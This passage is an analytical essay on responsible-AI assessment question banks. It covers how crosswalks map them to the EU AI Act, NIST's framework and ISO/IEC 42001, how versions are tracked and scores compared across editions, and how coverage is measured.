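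The number of requirements also depends on how finely a reader divides the text. In *UGAF-ITS*, a scheme for AI in road transport, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) found 37 requirements in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and 55 in ISO/IEC 42001. Lee and colleagues found 25 in the whole Act, 21 of them for high-risk systems, and 30 in the standard. If they had also divided the standard into 55 requirements, the same 22 additions would have been 40% of its requirements rather than 73%.

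ISO/IEC 42001 added so many questions mainly because it covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, whereas the bank's five original sources mostly cover particular systems and projects. All 22 additions went into the AI management category, where they now make up more than half of the 40 questions. They cover topics such as leadership, staff competence and project management. A bank for assessing single projects could reasonably have left many of them out.

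Comparing the bank with the AI Act added fewer questions, some of them on general-purpose models, which Lee and colleagues had not previously examined in depth. They conclude that they have validated the bank's conformity with mainstream regulations and standards. This conclusion is too strong, because they wrote questions for the requirements they found missing, and any bank would match the Act after that. A real test would be to have someone else divide up the Act, or to try the bank on a law the team had not used.

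### What a low yield can mean

The inclusivity team rejected 380 of the 395 questions generated from the literature. The most favourable explanation is that the bank's 223 existing questions already covered the subject well. Many of the new ones must have been repeats.

The team also removed questions it considered irrelevant, but it doesn't report how many it removed for each reason. The result is good evidence that the bank covered the challenges in the review if 350 were duplicates, but it mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote poor questions if 350 were irrelevant. The team could have made this clear with little extra work by recording the reason for each rejection and the ID of any matching question.

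The 15 added questions came from at most 15 of the 79 challenges, unless the team merged questions from several, so at least 64 challenges probably added nothing. It would be useful to know whether existing questions already covered those 64, because a challenge can also drop out if all five of its generated questions were bad.

The low yield from the RAI Question Bank has a clearer cause: Shams and colleagues considered only its questions about bias and fairness. They went through all 245 questions, picked out 16 on those topics, rejected one because it didn't fit their framework, and added the other 15. Those 15 were 6% of the whole bank but 94% of the questions about bias and fairness.

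They report no duplicates among the 16, which is surprising for a bank with so many other questions on bias. The new questions may have covered details that the others lacked, or the team may have checked for duplicates less strictly at this stage. Either way, the small number of additions is not evidence that the bank was nearly complete.

The filter was also narrow. The RAI Question Bank's 12 questions on identifying bias and 8 on diversity and inclusion already make 20, and it has another 12 on how a system affects different groups. Its four questions on contestability would not pass a filter for bias and fairness either, although they matter for inclusion. An applicant who gets a refusal in a language she reads badly may need help to appeal, even if the ranking was fair.

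The yield can also be low because the new source repeats the old ones. This cause is the hardest to detect, since the result looks the same as good coverage.

### Sources with shared ancestors

The inclusivity bank's sources have a lot in common. The guidelines drew on the same team's literature review, and GPT-4o wrote questions from both using the same approach. The RAI Question Bank comes from another team at Data61. Didar Zowghi, who worked on the inclusivity bank and its guidelines, had earlier written a catalogue of responsible AI practices with three of the RAI bank's authors. Both banks also draw on NIST publications.

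Some of the overlap is copying. The RAI bank's broad question about whether a system respects human rights, diversity and autonomy appears word for word in the inclusivity bank, so anyone who counts this match as agreement between the two banks is counting one question twice.

The RAI team's comparison has a similar problem. The AI Act's recitals cite the ethics guidelines of the European expert group that wrote ALTAI, one of the bank's five original sources. Questions from ALTAI should therefore match parts of the Act fairly well, which may be one reason why comparing the bank with the Act added only 10 questions.

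Shared ancestry between a question bank and the source used to check it can distort estimates of the bank's coverage. Suppose a bank covers 100 topics and a second source lists 60, of which 50 are already in the bank. If the source is independent, the bank seems to cover 50/60, or 83%, of the subject, which would then have about 120 topics. The bank and the source contain 110 between them, so about 10 would be missing from both. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

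Now suppose that the second source's writers took 20 of the 50 shared topics from the same guideline as the bank's writers. Only the second source's other 40 topics are a fair test, and the bank has 30 of them, or 75%. The estimate for the whole subject rises to 133 topics, and the number missing from both rises from 10 to 23. Even this estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all topics are equally easy to find, and some are hard for anyone to find.

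For the same reason, the number of frameworks that share a theme is weak evidence of its importance. In the current RAI Question Bank, six of the seven sources contribute to privacy and security, six to reliability and safety, and six to accountability. Only two, from Canada and New South Wales, contribute to contestability. Someone could easily conclude from these counts that contestability matters less.

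But the count depends partly on which category the team put each question in. Lee and colleagues note that other frameworks deal with contestability implicitly, under transparency or fairness. The bank also has two questions under accountability about whether people harmed by a system can get redress. Moving them to another category would change the counts without changing any framework. ALTAI and the AI Act also count as two sources, although they are related.

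If six frameworks include a theme, an organisation can probably reuse its answers on that theme in several assessments. The number of frameworks is weak evidence of how likely a problem is or how much it would hurt anyone.

The RAI team could test its sources more directly by rebuilding the bank from four of the five original frameworks and counting how many questions from the fifth had no match. Repeating this for each framework would show what each one adds. The internal IDs that link questions to their frameworks should make this feasible.

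Comparing a question bank with a system design can reveal more than comparing it with another framework. Lee and colleagues also compared their bank with a design for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The design has five safety components, such as a recorder that logs what the agent does. The team listed 13 questions for these components and traced 11 to existing frameworks. They gave no source for the other two, which are about registering the outside tools and models an agent uses and checking where they came from. The seven frameworks apparently had no good match for these two questions, although an engineer designing an agent would soon need to answer both.

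### Making a crosswalk

A team can make a crosswalk in four steps.

Butt and colleagues split each framework's text into requirements and gave each one an identifier, a one-sentence summary and the minimum evidence needed to show it had been met. They excluded eight of about 45 obligations in the AI Act because only outside bodies, such as market regulators, can carry them out. They also excluded 10 of the 72 outcomes in NIST's framework because these set the context for controls, for instance by involving stakeholders.

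Exclusions like these are sensible for an engineering tool, but they should be stated clearly. An assessor of inclusivity would probably rank stakeholder involvement near the top, yet if it is excluded at the start, the crosswalk can still show high coverage of the remaining items.

**Match the requirements.** Software can suggest candidates, but a person has to decide. Butt and colleagues apply three tests to each pair:

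- *Intent:* do both requirements concern the same thing and call for the same action?
- *Evidence:* would one document satisfy an assessor for both?
- *Strictness:* would anyone who meets one requirement automatically meet the other?

An example about data from Butt et al. shows why the intent test needs both parts. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the quality of training data and also requires a search for bias. Both duties concern the same data set, but making it complete and examining it for bias are different jobs, so Butt et al. put them under separate controls. One report can supply the evidence for both, so the split creates no extra paperwork.

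**Label the relation.** A bare tick shows only that somebody saw a connection. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, offer a more flexible method, which they developed for cybersecurity and privacy. It lets people record relationships in different degrees of detail, in formats that both humans and software can read. For a question bank, five labels are enough:

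| Relation of question to requirement | Meaning | What a true "yes" shows | What a true "no" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | They cover the same thing | Requirement met | Requirement not met |
| Narrower | The question covers only part of the requirement | Part of it met | Requirement not met |
| Broader | The question covers the requirement and more | Requirement met | Unclear, as the problem may lie in the extra part |
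| Overlapping | They share a part, and each has something extra | Shared part met | Unclear |
| None | They share nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The labels matter most for narrower questions, where a "no" shows that a requirement isn't met but a "yes" doesn't show that it is, a difference that a table of ticks hides. For example, if a law requires overseers to have both training and authority, an untrained overseer is enough to show a failure, but a trained one may still lack authority.

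Standard labels also let organisations use one another's work. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) describes a standard way to state how concepts in different documents relate, so each organisation doesn't have to invent one.

For the RAI Question Bank, one researcher extracted the requirements and three others reviewed them. This should catch bad entries, but reviewers who start from a finished list can easily overlook a requirement that isn't on it. It would be better if a second researcher split and labeled at least a sample of the text without seeing the first researcher's work.

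Butt and colleagues plan such a test, in which two governance practitioners will independently classify 30 requirements, 10 from each framework, using the published instructions. The researchers have set a target for chance-corrected agreement and say they will revise the crosswalk if the classifications prove unstable. They had not run the test when they published, so the current crosswalk reflects one team's reading.

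Whoever settles a disagreement should write down the reason. Butt and his co-authors keep short records of which source took precedence and why. If the law changes, the next editor can see which decisions depended on the old wording.

### One question about human oversight

An assessor wants to know whether staff overseeing the housing office's ranking system can set aside a ranking they think is wrong. The question is about human oversight, which all three frameworks cover, so a simple crosswalk would match it to all three.

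| Text | What it calls for | Relation of the question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | The office's overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Narrower | Whether they have the skill and time to spot a bad ranking |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design lets people monitor it, guard against relying on it too much, reverse its output and stop it | Overlapping | Whether anyone can stop the whole system |
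| NIST framework, Manage 2.4 | The organisation has ways to override or switch off a system that isn't working as intended, and people know who is responsible | Overlapping | Who decides to switch it off, and when |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.9.2 | The organisation defines and documents its processes for using AI responsibly | Overlapping | Whether the process covers anything besides overruling |

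None of the four relations is "equal". A yes is useful under every framework but is not enough to satisfy any of them.

The reason for a "no" answer also matters. If the software has no way to change a ranking, the supplier may have failed to meet Article 14. If the software allows changes but the office forbids its clerks to make them, the problem is the office's and comes under Article 26. The crosswalk should therefore record who has each duty, and the assessor should ask why the answer was "no" before blaming anyone.

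Published crosswalks divide human oversight differently. Lee and colleagues summarise Article 14 as one requirement that includes monitoring, over-reliance, reversing outputs and a stop button. Their compliance score uses 21 questions for 21 requirements, so a single yes has to cover all of these. Butt and colleagues use two controls, one for designing oversight and one for overriding and stopping the system. Dhiman uses one row for the whole subject, which is enough for finding the relevant passages, but an auditor needs more detail.

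The strictness test doesn't decide between the two requirements here either. Butt and his co-authors point out that the Act describes ways to intervene in detail, while the ISO standard calls for documented management of oversight, so they keep both requirements in the combined control. This is the right choice, because an office could have a good stop button and no documented process, or the reverse, although it makes the control longer than either original.

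### Three unified control sets

A unified control set goes further than a crosswalk by replacing the matching requirements of several frameworks with one list of controls, so an organisation can do the work once and reuse it. Three recent sets have been tested in quite different ways, but none of the tests shows that an organisation using the set would pass an audit.

#### Credo AI's Unified Control Framework

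Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, released its Unified Control Framework, with 42 controls, in 2025. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) describes how Credo AI's framework connects these controls to 50 risk scenarios, so a user can start from a risk and find the controls that address it. Starting from risks has an advantage over starting from laws, because a risk can matter before any law mentions it.

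Credo AI tested the framework by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act. This shows that the controls can accommodate one law that the framework's developers chose, but not that they would fit a law with a different structure or reduce companies' work. Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law, as Dhiman reports, so the mapping needs redoing.

Shariff's more basic objection is that the framework can't verify whether an organisation carries out its controls faithfully. This is true of every control set and question bank, because a list can specify what evidence to look for, but someone still has to examine it.

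#### UGAF-ITS

Butt and colleagues published UGAF-ITS in April 2026 for transport systems that spread AI across vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services. They reduced 154 requirements from the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to 12 controls. They assigned each control to the parts of the system where someone can enforce it and collect evidence. For example, the vehicle maker might keep records of drivers overriding the system, while the cloud operator assesses suppliers.

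A program tested the set by following every link from requirement to control to document and back. The set was also tested on four invented deployments, ranging from a city junction with 12 AI components to a rural one with two. For the three larger deployments, the controls covered an average of 91.7% of the requirements from each framework. For the city junction, 20 shared documents replaced 37 separate ones, a reduction of 46%. The reduction for the rural junction was 25%.

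The paper states that these results don't establish readiness for an audit. Even the internal consistency checks deserve some caution. The paper reports that all 154 requirements link to a control, but the coverage figures for the city junction, where all 12 controls apply, correspond to only 141. Most of its explanations for the remainder concern matters that it had supposedly excluded at the start.

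The references to the ISO standard are a more serious problem. Butt and colleagues correctly state that its list of controls has nine areas, numbered A.2 to A.10. But their crosswalk cites controls from 13 areas, up to A.18, and places human oversight under A.15, which does not exist in the standard. The program still reported no broken links because it checked only the links between its own entries, not whether they matched the standard's text.

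The reduction from 154 to 12 is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers calculate consolidation as

*C* = 1 − (number of controls / number of requirements),

which gives 1 − 12/154, or 92%. By this measure, a single control that read "Manage AI responsibly" would score 1 − 1/154, or 99%, and be useless. Butt and his co-authors tried other numbers of controls and acknowledge the difficulty. With eight controls, their other structural measures came out the same as with 12, even though the merger lost distinctions such as that between designing oversight and intervening in an emergency. With 36, no control drew on more than one framework. They chose 12 by judgement, because different people do the separate jobs at different times.

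#### Dhiman's taxonomy

In August 2026, Dhiman published a broader scheme that covers the same three documents and is meant for organisations in any sector. It has eight subject areas, including human oversight, data and suppliers. Five further layers compare the documents' purposes, what they govern, their ideas of risk, their controls and the evidence they expect. Each control links to its sources and the evidence for it.

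The test consists of two worked examples, a system that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first and one that scores applicants for credit. In the first, the radiologist still makes the decisions, and documenting this serves all three frameworks. The examples make the scheme easier to understand, but Dhiman invented them and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme in the field.

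Dhiman and the UGAF-ITS team both arrived at eight subject areas, and most of them match. This is weak confirmation, because both divided up the same three documents and Dhiman had read UGAF-ITS, so they would probably agree on a lot anyway. Dhiman describes the eight areas as independently derived, but also cites UGAF-ITS in support of them and follows its approach to tracing requirements.

A stronger test compares a tool's results with a source outside the tool. Butt and colleagues describe PASTA, which uses language models to assess AI systems against five policies, treating each policy separately. They ran a study with 12 participants and compared PASTA's results with expert judgements. The rank correlation was at least 0.626, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is a moderate result from a small study.

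### Differences that no table can remove

Dhiman argues that crosswalks often treat the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as nearly interchangeable once their wording lines up. In Dhiman's view, the three differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they understand risk, and better wording can't remove these differences.

The same advice can have different legal consequences depending on which document it appears in. If the housing office ignores advice in NIST's framework, it has only departed from voluntary guidance, but if the AI Act requires the same thing, the office may be breaking the law even if it holds an ISO certificate. Under Article 40 of the Act, companies that follow certain European standards will get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they comply unless shown otherwise. Dhiman points out that the EU must adopt those standards first.

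The documents also cover different things. The Act applies to individual systems and the companies that supply or use them. NIST's framework organises the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard covers an organisation's management as a whole. A bank may have a good general policy on data quality and still train its credit model on bad data. The policy would be evidence for the ISO standard, but the bank would need records for that model to satisfy the Act.

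A duty can move from one organization to another while the technology stays in the same place. Butt and colleagues explain that a user of a high-risk system can become its provider under Article 25, for example by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. They give the case of a transport authority that retrains a supplied model on local traffic and so takes on the provider's duties. A crosswalk that assigns duties by component would miss this change because the software may still be on the same server.

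The difference over risk is the hardest to handle. Under the Act, a system's risk level depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a list. Under NIST's framework, organisations measure risk in context. A small lender might test its credit-scoring system thoroughly and find little remaining risk, but its legal duties would stay the same because credit scoring is on the Act's list. A system with an unlisted purpose might do serious harm despite its lighter legal classification. Dhiman recommends recording the legal classification and the measured risk separately. Averaging them would be a mistake, because neither changes the other.

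The argument is convincing against tables of ticks, but less so against crosswalks in general. A good crosswalk can have columns for legal force, who has the duty and whether the requirement applies to a system or an organisation, so that readers don't overlook these differences. Dhiman's own scheme does much the same. Dhiman also gives no cases of organisations that got into trouble by relying on a simple crosswalk, so it is unclear how much damage simple crosswalks do.

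### Why crosswalks are still useful

Without a crosswalk between the frameworks, the certification, internal risk management and legal teams may each ask the same engineer for the same logs, then file different versions. Dhiman thinks the three documents overlap enough to justify one shared library of controls and evidence, since they all call for risk management, documentation, human oversight and attention throughout a system's life.

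The size of the saving is uncertain. The 46% reduction in UGAF-ITS depends on Butt and colleagues' own list of the 37 documents that separate programmes would produce. The saving would be 39% with a list of 33 documents and 51% with a list of 41. They publish the full list so that others can correct it, but nobody has yet counted the documents in a real organisation before and after.

Finding gaps in a question bank is probably more valuable than reducing paperwork. The RAI team's comparison was imperfect, but it led to 32 new questions. A crosswalk shows both requirements with no matching question and questions with no matching requirement. An unmatched question may be a leftover that the team can delete, or it may concern a harm that lawmakers haven't addressed yet, so someone should review it before deleting it.

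A crosswalk is more useful for finding failures than for confirming compliance. Most questions are narrower than the requirements they match, so a single "no" can reveal failures under several frameworks, while a single "yes" is little evidence that any of the requirements is fully met. For example, if the housing office's clerks can't override a bad ranking, the assessor can alert the lawyers, the risk manager and the ISO auditor on the same day. All three would still have more questions to ask if the clerks could override it.

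## Keeping versions as laws and systems change

A crosswalk is correct only for the editions of the documents it compares. An assessor could match a question to a duty in the AI Act this year and find next year that the duty has a new start date, or that the question has been reworded or removed from the bank. Unless somebody records these changes, the housing office can't tell whether a different result reflects a change in its own work or in the questionnaire.

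### What to record about a question

The RAI Question Bank has the beginnings of a good record. Lee and colleagues gave the source questions internal IDs and the finished ones global IDs, so the team can trace a finished question back to its source. Tracing it from one version of the bank to the next takes more information. This is what a fuller record for the auditability question could look like, with invented IDs and an invented reason:

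| Field | Possible entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Q-147 | Software attaches an old answer to a different question |
| Source and edition | ALTAI, draft of April 2019 | Nobody can find the original wording |
| Date | August 2024 | Nobody knows which wording a team answered |
| Reason for change | Examples removed to shorten the question | A later editor puts them back |
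| Predecessor | Q-31, May 2023 | The question seems to be new |

A question should keep its ID when an editor corrects a spelling mistake. If a team could truthfully give a different answer to the new wording, the question needs a new ID, with the old one listed as its predecessor. In the bank's first version, the auditability question includes "traceability and logging" as examples, but Lee and colleagues later quote it without them. An office that lets auditors interview its staff but keeps no logs might say yes to the short wording and no to the long one.

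The record for a merged question needs to list the several questions it came from. A deleted question should stay in an archive with the date and reason for its deletion, and nobody should reuse its ID.

The edition of a source matters because its text can change while its name stays the same. The RAI bank's labels identify a framework but not its edition. Lee and colleagues cite the 2020 version of ALTAI in one place and the 2019 guidelines, which contained its draft, in another. ALTAI's final wording mentions where the training data came from, but the auditability question in the bank's first version doesn't, so the question probably comes from the draft.

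The label "NSW" is now ambiguous too, because the team used the state's 2022 framework, which the government later renamed and revised to treat generative AI solutions as an "elevated risk". *AI for public servants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a newer edition that also covers AI agents.

Even an exact reference to a clause can go out of date. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes the Canadian assessment compulsory, requires departments to consult their lawyers early. Older Government of Canada instructions cite this duty as subsection 6.3.8. In the directive's 2023 edition, the duty is in 6.3.10, and 6.3.8 covers what to do if the system is unavailable. By October 2025, the duty had moved to 6.3.12. A question labelled "Directive, 6.3.8" could therefore be about consulting lawyers or about backup plans, depending on the edition.

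### From 293 questions to 245

The RAI bank's first version had 293 questions in 31 categories, and the current one has 245 in 26. The totals for each principle changed very unevenly:

| Principle | Questions, 2023 | Questions, current | Source frameworks, 2023 | Source frameworks, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 71 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-centred values | 19 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 38 | 32 | 5 | 4 |
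| Privacy and security | 46 | 47 | 5 | 6 |
| Reliability and safety | 49 | 42 | 4 | 6 |
| Transparency and explainability | 30 | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Contestability | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability | 36 | 57 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 293 | 245 | | |

The team added 32 questions from the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, so at most 213 of the current questions come from the first version. At least 80 of the original 293 were therefore deleted or merged into others.

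Accountability grew by 21 questions, probably mostly because of the ISO standard, which contributed 22 questions to the bank. Lee and colleagues note that the standard emphasises accountability and deals mainly with management. The new accountability questions are therefore probably mostly about how organisations manage their AI work, though a reader who saw only the totals might think the team had found many new accountability risks in AI systems.

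The drop in the number of wellbeing questions is harder to explain. The team may have moved some of the 57 missing questions to other principles. Fairness, for example, now has 12 questions on the people a system affects, and some of these could have started out under wellbeing. But fairness also shrank, so it must have lost more questions than it gained.

Judging by the source counts, the team seems to have done more than merge duplicates. A merged question should keep the source labels of all the questions it combines, so merging alone wouldn't reduce the number of frameworks behind a principle. For transparency, that number fell from five to four even though the AI Act was added as a source. Unless some labels were lost, at least two of the original five frameworks no longer contribute any questions on transparency.

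Lee and colleagues say they revised the categories and questions "to improve clarity and usability" after trying the bank on real projects. That is a reasonable motive, but their account of the revision doesn't identify the 80 or more lost questions or give a reason for each. It also doesn't make clear whether the surviving questions kept their 2023 global IDs. If number 120 is now a different question, a company that stored its 2023 answers by number could match its answer about audit trails to a question about data privacy.

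A spreadsheet with 293 rows would fix this. Each row would have the old ID, the new ID if there is one, and a few words on what happened. The team must have made all these decisions anyway, so most of the extra work would be writing them down at the time.

### A revision that left the total unchanged

Shams and colleagues describe each version of the inclusivity question bank in turn, which makes its history much easier to follow. They produced the fourth version because a new edition of the guidelines behind the bank contained 11 revised guidelines. They used GPT-4o to write questions for those 11, compared these with the existing questions, and changed some wording. The total stayed at 264 questions.

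The unchanged total of 264 questions may mean that the existing questions already covered the new advice, or that the guidelines changed little. But a question can also change in an important way without affecting the total. Suppose a guideline had recommended consulting disabled users and now recommends paying them for their time. Rewording one question would keep the total at 264, but a team that consulted people without paying them would have to change its answer from yes to no. Anyone with answers to the third version needs to know which questions to ask again, and the description of the fourth version doesn't list them.

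The name of the final version is uncertain too. Shams and colleagues write that the bank went through eight versions and that V8 followed their trial with simulated personas, but later in the paper they call the final version V9.

This could just be a numbering error, but the two passages also describe different changes. In the first, the team reworded seven questions. In the second, it also removed redundant or unclear questions and added new ones. Version 7 and the final bank both have 253 questions, so the team must have added as many as it removed. Someone with a file named "V8" can't be sure that it is the published bank.

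### How Canada revised its assessment

Changes to the Canadian government's question bank are much easier to trace. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* is an early version from when the directive was still a proposal, and has around 57 questions. A later edition, which seems to predate the 2023 amendments, has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The October 2025 edition has 65 on risk and 41 on mitigation.

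Public reviews explain many of the changes. For example, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive was unclear about when departments had to publish their assessments. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) then required departments to publish them before launching a system. The amendments also added questions about why a department wants to automate a decision and how the system might affect people with disabilities.

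The slides for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) mark new text in bold and strike through deleted text. They give a short reason for many changes to the directive, but the reasons for changes to the questions are more general, such as responding to feedback and clarifying intent.

Rewording a question to clarify it can change the correct answer, as one question on the slides shows. The old wording was "Are clients in this line of business particularly vulnerable?", and the proposed replacement was "Does the line of business serve vulnerable populations?" By spring 2025, "vulnerable populations" had become "equity denied groups". A program for families who have lost their homes in a flood serves vulnerable people, but those families may not belong to an equity-denied group. An official could therefore truthfully answer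 yes in 2024 and no in 2025 about the same program.

The drafts also show why a question's position is a poor identifier. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), question 5.2 is about whether the system complies with an accessibility standard. In the revised *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), question 5.2 is about who developed the system, and the accessibility question has moved to 5.7.

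Another question, on whether the institution has assigned accountability for the system, moved from 11.4, in the section on mitigation, to 5.5, in the section on risk. In the 2024 draft, a yes would presumably have earned the department mitigation points, but in the later text the question is in the part of the form that determines the risk score.

New technology can change how people understand a question even if nobody edits it. Both drafts ask whether a model is "discriminative" or "generative", and give two old statistical methods, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, as examples of generative models. Without these examples, many officials would think of chatbots. The examples make the intended meaning clearer to a statistician but may puzzle everyone else.

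Outsiders can follow the development of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an online form, through its public code, *aia-eia-js*. According to the project page, the questions and answers are mainly in one file, so comparing two versions of that file reveals most edits to the wording. The form displays a version number and lets officials save their answers and reload them later. A saved file will work properly in a new version of the form only if its labels still refer to the same questions.

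A date alone doesn't show which edition a department used. The 2023 amendments gave new systems six months to comply and existing systems a year, so two departments could follow different rules on the same day. In late 2025, both the old and the new form were available until 31 December.

The 2025 text begins with a useful field called "Published AIA version number". However, the label could mean the version of the department's own assessment or of the questionnaire, and readers need both. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, which public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools, avoids this confusion with separate fields for the record's ID, the version of the standard, the completion date and later updates.

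### When the law changes

Assessors should ask the same questions despite the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, but the postponement changes what the answers mean. For example, they still need to know whether the housing office's overseers can set aside a bad ranking. If the overseers can't do this in December 2026, the office has a year to fix the problem. If they still can't in December 2027, the office may be breaking the law.

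Lee and colleagues' compliance score makes no such distinction. It labels any system below the chosen threshold "non-compliant", even though the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The simplest repair is to give each legal requirement its own start date, which the software can use to choose between "not ready" and "non-compliant". Dhiman uses the same principle, keeping deadlines separate from controls so that a delay doesn't require rewriting the controls. Version control software also keeps a history of every edit to Dhiman's crosswalk.

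Besides moving dates, the EU amendment banned AI systems for generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026. Lee and colleagues finished their comparison with the Act well before the amendment, so the RAI bank needs to be checked against the Act again and probably needs a new question.

The evidence needed to support an answer may also change, even when the question and the legal duty stay the same. The law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission must now publish guidance for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, to help companies comply with as little burden as possible. If the guidance lets a manufacturer reuse its existing safety file, an assessor should accept that file as evidence.

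Editors should be careful with laws still under negotiation. EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act simplification position* warned that the amendment would weaken the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The text could still change at that point, so it would have been better to mark a training question for review and wait for the final law than to rewrite it immediately.

Colorado made a bigger change when it repealed and replaced its AI Act in 2026. The original act recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as grounds for an affirmative defence, which can protect a company even if the facts alleged against it are true. A lender could therefore have had a legal reason to record that it followed NIST's framework. The lender may still follow it, but whether this helps in court depends on the new law.

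When a new act replaces an old one, an editor should record when each link to the old act ended, then compare the new law with the questions one requirement at a time. Simply replacing the old act's name throughout the bank would wrongly assume that every requirement had survived. The editor should keep the old links in the archive so that people can understand earlier assessments. A question that no longer matches any law may still be worth asking, since people can suffer the same harm after a repeal.

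### Comparing scores from two versions

Comparing raw scores from different versions of an assessment can mislead. In the older edition of the Government of Canada's tool, which had 51 risk questions, the maximum raw score was 126, so 40 points was 32%, which put a project at Level II. In the October 2025 edition, the maximum is 169, so 40 points is 24%, which is Level I. Under the 2023 directive, Level II projects needed review by at least one qualified expert, and Level I projects needed none. The same project probably wouldn't score 40 on both editions, because the newer one has more questions that can add points. But someone comparing two projects by raw score alone could easily treat different results as equal.

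Small revisions can also change a system's level. The maximum mitigation score was 75 in October 2025 and is now 77. A department with 61 points used to have 81% of the maximum, enough for the 15% deduction from its risk score. It now has 79% and gets no deduction. Losing the deduction would move the housing grant system, which has a raw score of 90, from Level II to Level III.

Percentages don't solve the problem if the questions have become harder or easier. Suppose the housing office answers 20 yes-or-no questions in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and that 10 of the questions are the same in both years:

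| Questions | Yeses in 2025 | Yeses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 shared questions | 6 | 8 |
| 10 questions only in the old version | 8 | not asked |
| 10 questions only in the new version | not asked | 4 |
| Total | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The office seems to have got worse, but it improved from 6 to 8 on the shared questions. The total fell because the editors replaced questions on which the office had 8 yeses with questions on which it has only 4:

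change in total = (8 − 6) + (4 − 8) = −2

The four "yes" answers to the new questions matter because they may reveal problems that the old version missed. But they aren't evidence of a decline, since nobody knows how the office would have answered those questions in 2025.

To convert whole scores from one version to the other, the bank's developers could have a group of organisations complete both at about the same time. If the group averages 13 on the old version and 10 on the new one, the new version is about 3 points harder, and the office's new score of 12 is roughly equal to an old score of 15. Exam boards use more careful versions of this method, called equating. Adding a fixed number of points fails near the top of the scale, where a new score of 19 would become 22 out of 20. Canada could have tried something similar in late 2025, when both of its forms were available.

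The shared questions must also represent the whole bank. If all 10 were about privacy, they would show only whether the office had improved on privacy. For the RAI bank, a shared set could include at most 14 of the 71 wellbeing questions from 2023, unless some now appear under other principles. Without a published list of old and new IDs, outsiders would have to find the shared questions by comparing the wording.

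Teams may also do better on shared questions because they have seen them before and prepared the paperwork. If the office has replaced its ranking software since 2025, the two scores are for different systems, so the report should record both the software version and the bank version.

Keeping questions unchanged also keeps their faults. Suppose one of the 10 shared questions turns out to ask about training and working time together. The editor should split it, but the office would then lose part of its comparison with 2025. A good compromise is to ask both the old and the new wording for one round and then retire the old one.

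## How much the question banks cover

A bank with 250 questions looks thorough, but its size doesn't show what is missing. Coverage is a better guide, and it is a simple fraction:

coverage = (items on a list that at least one question addresses) / (all items on the list)

A question bank's measured coverage depends heavily on who made the list of topics it is checked against. Lee and colleagues formed the RAI Question Bank's 65 sub-categories by grouping its questions, so its 100% coverage of them is uninformative. Its full coverage of the EU AI Act's requirements is just as uninformative, because the team filled the gaps it found. To find gaps, an assessor needs a list made by people who didn't have the bank in mind.

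Measured coverage also depends on how detailed the list is. A question about a stop button may fully cover an item called "human oversight", but it covers only one of four items if the list has separate entries for training, authority, working time and a stop button.

### What the question counts show

| Principle | Questions | Share of bank | Sub-categories | Questions per sub-category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
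| Accountability | 57 | 23% | 14 | 4.1 |
| Privacy and security | 47 | 19% | 9 | 5.2 |
| Reliability and safety | 42 | 17% | 11 | 3.8 |
| Fairness | 32 | 13% | 6 | 5.3 |
| Transparency and explainability | 32 | 13% | 9 | 3.6 |
| Human-centred values | 17 | 7% | 5 | 3.4 |
| Wellbeing | 14 | 6% | 7 | 2.0 |
| Contestability | 4 | 2% | 4 | 1.0 |

Accountability has 14 times as many questions as contestability. The counts mostly reflect how much the source documents contain on each subject, not how important it is. Without the 22 questions from ISO/IEC 42001, for example, accountability would have 35, fewer than privacy or reliability.

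The accountability questions are also unevenly distributed. Of the 57, 40 are about managing AI work in general, 11 about auditability, three about who is responsible, two about redress and one about trade-offs. A housing applicant whom the ranking system had wrongly placed near the bottom would probably care most about the two redress questions and the four on contestability, which together are only six of the bank's 245 questions.

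Contestability has four sub-categories, almost as many as human-centred values has, but the bank contains only one question for each. If the head of the housing office wrongly answers yes to one of these questions, there is no second question on the same topic that might expose the mistake.

### Why one reader found 32 fairness questions and another found 16

Lee and colleagues put 32 questions under fairness, but Shams and colleagues searched the same bank and found only 16 on bias and fairness. Fairness therefore makes up 13% of the bank by the first count and 7% by the second.

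Both counts are reasonable. The 32 include 12 questions about which people a system affects, and someone searching for questions about bias could easily pass over them. The same person might also pick questions from outside the principle, such as one under privacy about the quality of training data. Shams and colleagues don't list their 16 questions, so some of them may not be among the 32.

The number of questions in a category is therefore a poor measure of how much the bank contains on a subject. Measuring that requires comparing the text of every question, whatever its category, with an outside list.

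### Estimating the number of missing questions

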